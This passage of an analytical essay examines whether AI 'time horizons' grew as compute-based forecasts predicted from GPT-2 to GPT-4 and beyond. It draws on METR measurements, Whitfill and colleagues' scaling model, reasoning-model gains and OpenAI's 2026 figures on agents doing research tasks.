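The gain from a tenfold increase in effective compute varies about twofold across the table. This variation only modestly affects the predicted end of the next jump, because a higher efficiency estimate makes the first jump larger but also makes effective compute accumulate faster during the next one. Suppose that raw computation grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of an Epoch AI estimate cited by Whitfill and colleagues, and that efficiency keeps improving at its old rate. Matching the effective compute gained from GPT-2 to GPT-4 then takes 5.2 years if efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year and 4.6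 years if it improves 37-fold. The next jump should therefore end between late 2027 and mid-2028, counting from GPT-4's release.

Both figures are longer than the 49 months the first jump took. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI increased raw training computation about 8-fold a year, nearly twice Epoch's figure for leading models generally. Based on compute alone, then, the next jump would be slower than the last.

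Whitfill and colleagues also measured the return on compute more directly, using two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but not much in training method, so comparing them shows what extra computation does when efficiency stays the same. The researchers converted benchmark scores to get most of the horizons, and for Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with computation over about a 10,000-fold range. Once each family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope for all 30 data points accounted for 91% of the remaining variation.

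Adjusting for how well each developer balanced model size against training data improved the fit to 95% and gave a slope of 0.454. At that slope, ten times the computation makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454). That is 1.5 doublings, near the top of the range in the table.

At this slope, a 120-fold rise in the horizon over the first jump would need about 4.6 factors of ten of effective compute, and raw computation already supplied 3.5 to 4. Efficiency would then have improved only 1.4-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which is below the bottom of Whitfill and colleagues' interval. With efficiency gains of 3.5-fold a year, the same growth in raw computation should have lengthened the horizon about 500-fold.

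The simplest explanation is that the slope, which comes from 2024 models, doesn't apply exactly to GPT-2. The estimate of GPT-2's horizon could also be too long. If the horizon were half a second, the measured multiple would be 480 and the discrepancy would almost disappear. But the estimate rests on too few questions to tell which explanation is right.

### Whether equal compute brings an equal gain

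The most doubtful assumption in Aschenbrenner's argument is that another rise of the same size will bring the same gain. Whitfill and colleagues express this assumption mathematically, although they wanted to find out what happens if developers can't keep buying computation at the present rate.

They start by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training computation and *A* is efficiency. It follows that

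growth of horizon = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*),

where γ is the slope that they later estimated at 0.454. They then assume that efficiency improves because researchers run experiments, and that computation, more than researchers, limits how many experiments they run. On a standard economic model of research, the growth of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple *r* of the growth in computation spent on experiments. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, then

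growth of horizon = γ × (1 + *r*) × growth of total computation.

Between 2019 and 2025, total computation and the horizon both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. In this model, a constant γ means that the horizon is proportional to (*A* × *C*)^γ, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, whatever the starting point.

The formula also implies that if growth in computation halves, so does growth in the horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues also allowed for the number of researchers, growth in the horizon fell by 45% instead of 50%. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they found that a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

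One reason to distrust the equal gain is that the line through the Llama and Qwen models bends at the top, so extra computation may bring smaller and smaller gains. Using a bending curve increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues don't think two families of models settle the question either way.

But horizons have grown faster than this model allows. Their doubling time was 196 days over the long run and has been 89 days since 2024, so their growth rate has more than doubled. If γ and *r* are fixed, the growth rate of computation must have more than doubled too, from about 4-fold a year to more than 20-fold. Whitfill and colleagues plot OpenAI's research computation from 2018 to 2025 as an approximately straight line, with no such break.

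Efficiency improvements could instead explain the growth, but with raw computation growing 4.5-fold a year, efficiency would have to improve more than 100-fold a year to produce an 89-day doubling time. That number is calculated as whatever is needed, on top of computation, to match the observed horizon. Defining efficiency this way guarantees that equal effective compute brings equal gains, so the claim can be tested only with an efficiency estimate that doesn't come from the horizons.

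### The next jump took under three years

The horizon passed 8 hours between GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026). According to Lee, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2. The jump from GPT-4 to 8 hours took about 35 months, compared with 49 for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The later jump ended almost two years before the date predicted from computation.

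The 8-hour target is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4's horizon enters it twice. A longer horizon for GPT-4 makes the first jump bigger and also raises the point from which the next one starts:

target = (GPT-4's horizon)² / GPT-2's horizon.

| GPT-4's horizon | Horizon that repeats the jump | First model past it | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 minutes | 1.3 hours | o3 | 25 |
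| 3.5 minutes | 6 hours | GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6 | 33 to 35 |
| 4 minutes | 8 hours | Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| 6.9 minutes | 24 hours | GPT-6 Astra, at the latest | 42 |

The last row relies on the report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do tasks of about a working week. The figure for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to 8 or 20 hours. But Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more a few months later, so an error in Opus 4.6's figure would shift the date only slightly.

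In every row, the next jump took less time than the first. This holds across GPT-4's whole interval, but an error in GPT-2's horizon could overturn it. If that horizon were 1 second, all the targets would double and the last would become 48 hours, which the models of 2026 may not have reached.

### Compute, reinforcement learning or time to think

Time horizons grew at an uneven pace. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes, ten times GPT-4's. The horizon doubled 3.3 times in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, or about once every six months. It then doubled 4.2 times in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, or once every three and a half months. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to write out a long series of steps before they answer, so they use much more computation each time they run.

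In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released perplexity figures for the company's models in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

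If he is right, then OpenAI lengthened the horizon about 90-fold, from 4 minutes to 6 hours, with almost no gain in effective pretraining compute. The argument from GPT-2 gave no reason to expect this, because the earlier jump came with a vast increase in pretraining compute. Aschenbrenner did expect gains from unhobbling, but on top of a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, not instead of it.

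Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can change the scores. Perplexity has improved again since GPT-5.3, and Zvi calls the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

Researchers can test how much of a model's performance comes from computation at run time by forbidding it to write out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a horizon of about 30 minutes for Astra under this restriction. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar estimate using mathematics alone. The 30-minute estimate uses 37 benchmarks, but few of them have long tasks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten. With written reasoning and tools, the reported horizon is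 about 80 times as long.

Those two horizons come from different tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The model itself has improved more than 7- or 8-fold since GPT-4, even though the horizon went from 4 minutes to 30, because GPT-4 wrote out steps and used tools in METR's tests. Without them, its horizon would have been shorter than 4 minutes. The same researchers had predicted that horizons without written reasoning would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade, so the underlying models are improving quickly as well.

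More computation at run time can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon. In the Lyptus Research experiment, raising the token limit fivefold lengthened the horizon 3.4-fold, more than Whitfill and colleagues' slope gives for a tenfold increase in effective training compute.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus attributes much of the recent gains to code interpreters, programs that check results, and the harnesses that run models, rather than to larger models. That is plausible for commercial products such as Claude Code, but it explains less of METR's chart up to early 2025, because METR gave nearly all models the same scaffold and GPT-4 already had tools. A model can still get better at using the same tools, and reinforcement learning probably trains that skill.

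AI might also have sped up its own development, but too late to explain much of the jump to Opus 4.6. According to Infobae, METR was sure that faster growth in computation hadn't caused the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace since October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Only the last four of the jump's 35 months came after October 2025, and the horizon had already begun to grow faster in 2024.

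Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the best of the three explanations, though the evidence doesn't clearly separate the three, since a model trained to reason at length also costs more to run. If gains from these methods slow once reinforcement learning takes up much of a developer's computation, the quick jump after GPT-4 is weak evidence that another jump will be as quick.

### What an 8-hour horizon meant at OpenAI

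The horizon of 12 hours or a working week is a result on METR's tasks. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on what its coding agents do for its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates by the amount of human work a task would need:

| Human work needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

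Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

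METR's logistic formula turns these percentages into rough horizons. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October figures give a slope of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, and the March figures give a slope of 1 and a horizon of about 50 minutes. So the horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months on METR's latest chart. In October, it was about an eighteenth of the working week reported for Astra.

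Ramez Naam bases a broader critique on this gap in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which compares 80% horizons. He puts OpenAI's at about 16 minutes, after raising the company's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, covering a single period, that shows an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which forecast very rapid progress, overshot by more than 100 times. He attributes the overestimates to the selection of tasks, because a benchmark that a program can score leaves out the messiness of real work.

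However, METR hasn't published horizons for every model he compares, so he estimates them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This implies an 80% horizon of nearly 9 hours for OpenAI. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. Newer models would do better than Mythos Preview, so the real gap is probably between 15-fold and 33-fold.

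The best reply is that METR and OpenAI may be measuring different people's time. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its own comparison. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a job it counts as 2 hours could take one of METR's contractors 10 to 36 hours. That could explain the whole gap at 50% success. Naam acknowledges that an expert might be up to ten times faster, but says his gaps are larger than that. At 80% success, he is probably right that something else contributes, such as vague instructions, which METR's tasks are designed to avoid.

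Naam also argues that the gap is widening, and how fast the horizon grew depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The same rough calculation that gives a doubling in five months at 50% gives an 80% horizon that barely grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Agents improved faster at long tasks than at short ones, so the curve flattened. The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% ones because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Still, they agree with Naam's account of slow growth in reliable performance, which matters more than the 50% horizon to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

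A constant gap would only delay the benefits. Naam points out that under exponential growth a 100-fold difference is about seven doublings, which is the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His 33-fold gap is five doublings, or one and a half to two years at recent rates. If the gap keeps growing, the delay isn't limited to that. OpenAI's series covers less than a year, and nobody collected comparable data when GPT-4 was new, so we can't tell how much of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 carried over to real work.

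Zvi reads the same months very differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that progress has sped up but the public record hides it, because companies haven't released their strongest models. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. His evidence is METR's review of Anthropic, which rests on benchmarks that are easy to check. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two positions are compatible, since a model can improve faster on checkable tasks while lagging on the work that researchers give it.

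OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable despite the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and 27 of 28 in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 was a model that could do a researcher's job, but OpenAI's report describes something short of that. The researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said the main idea was his own but only began working well after Codex suggested a change.
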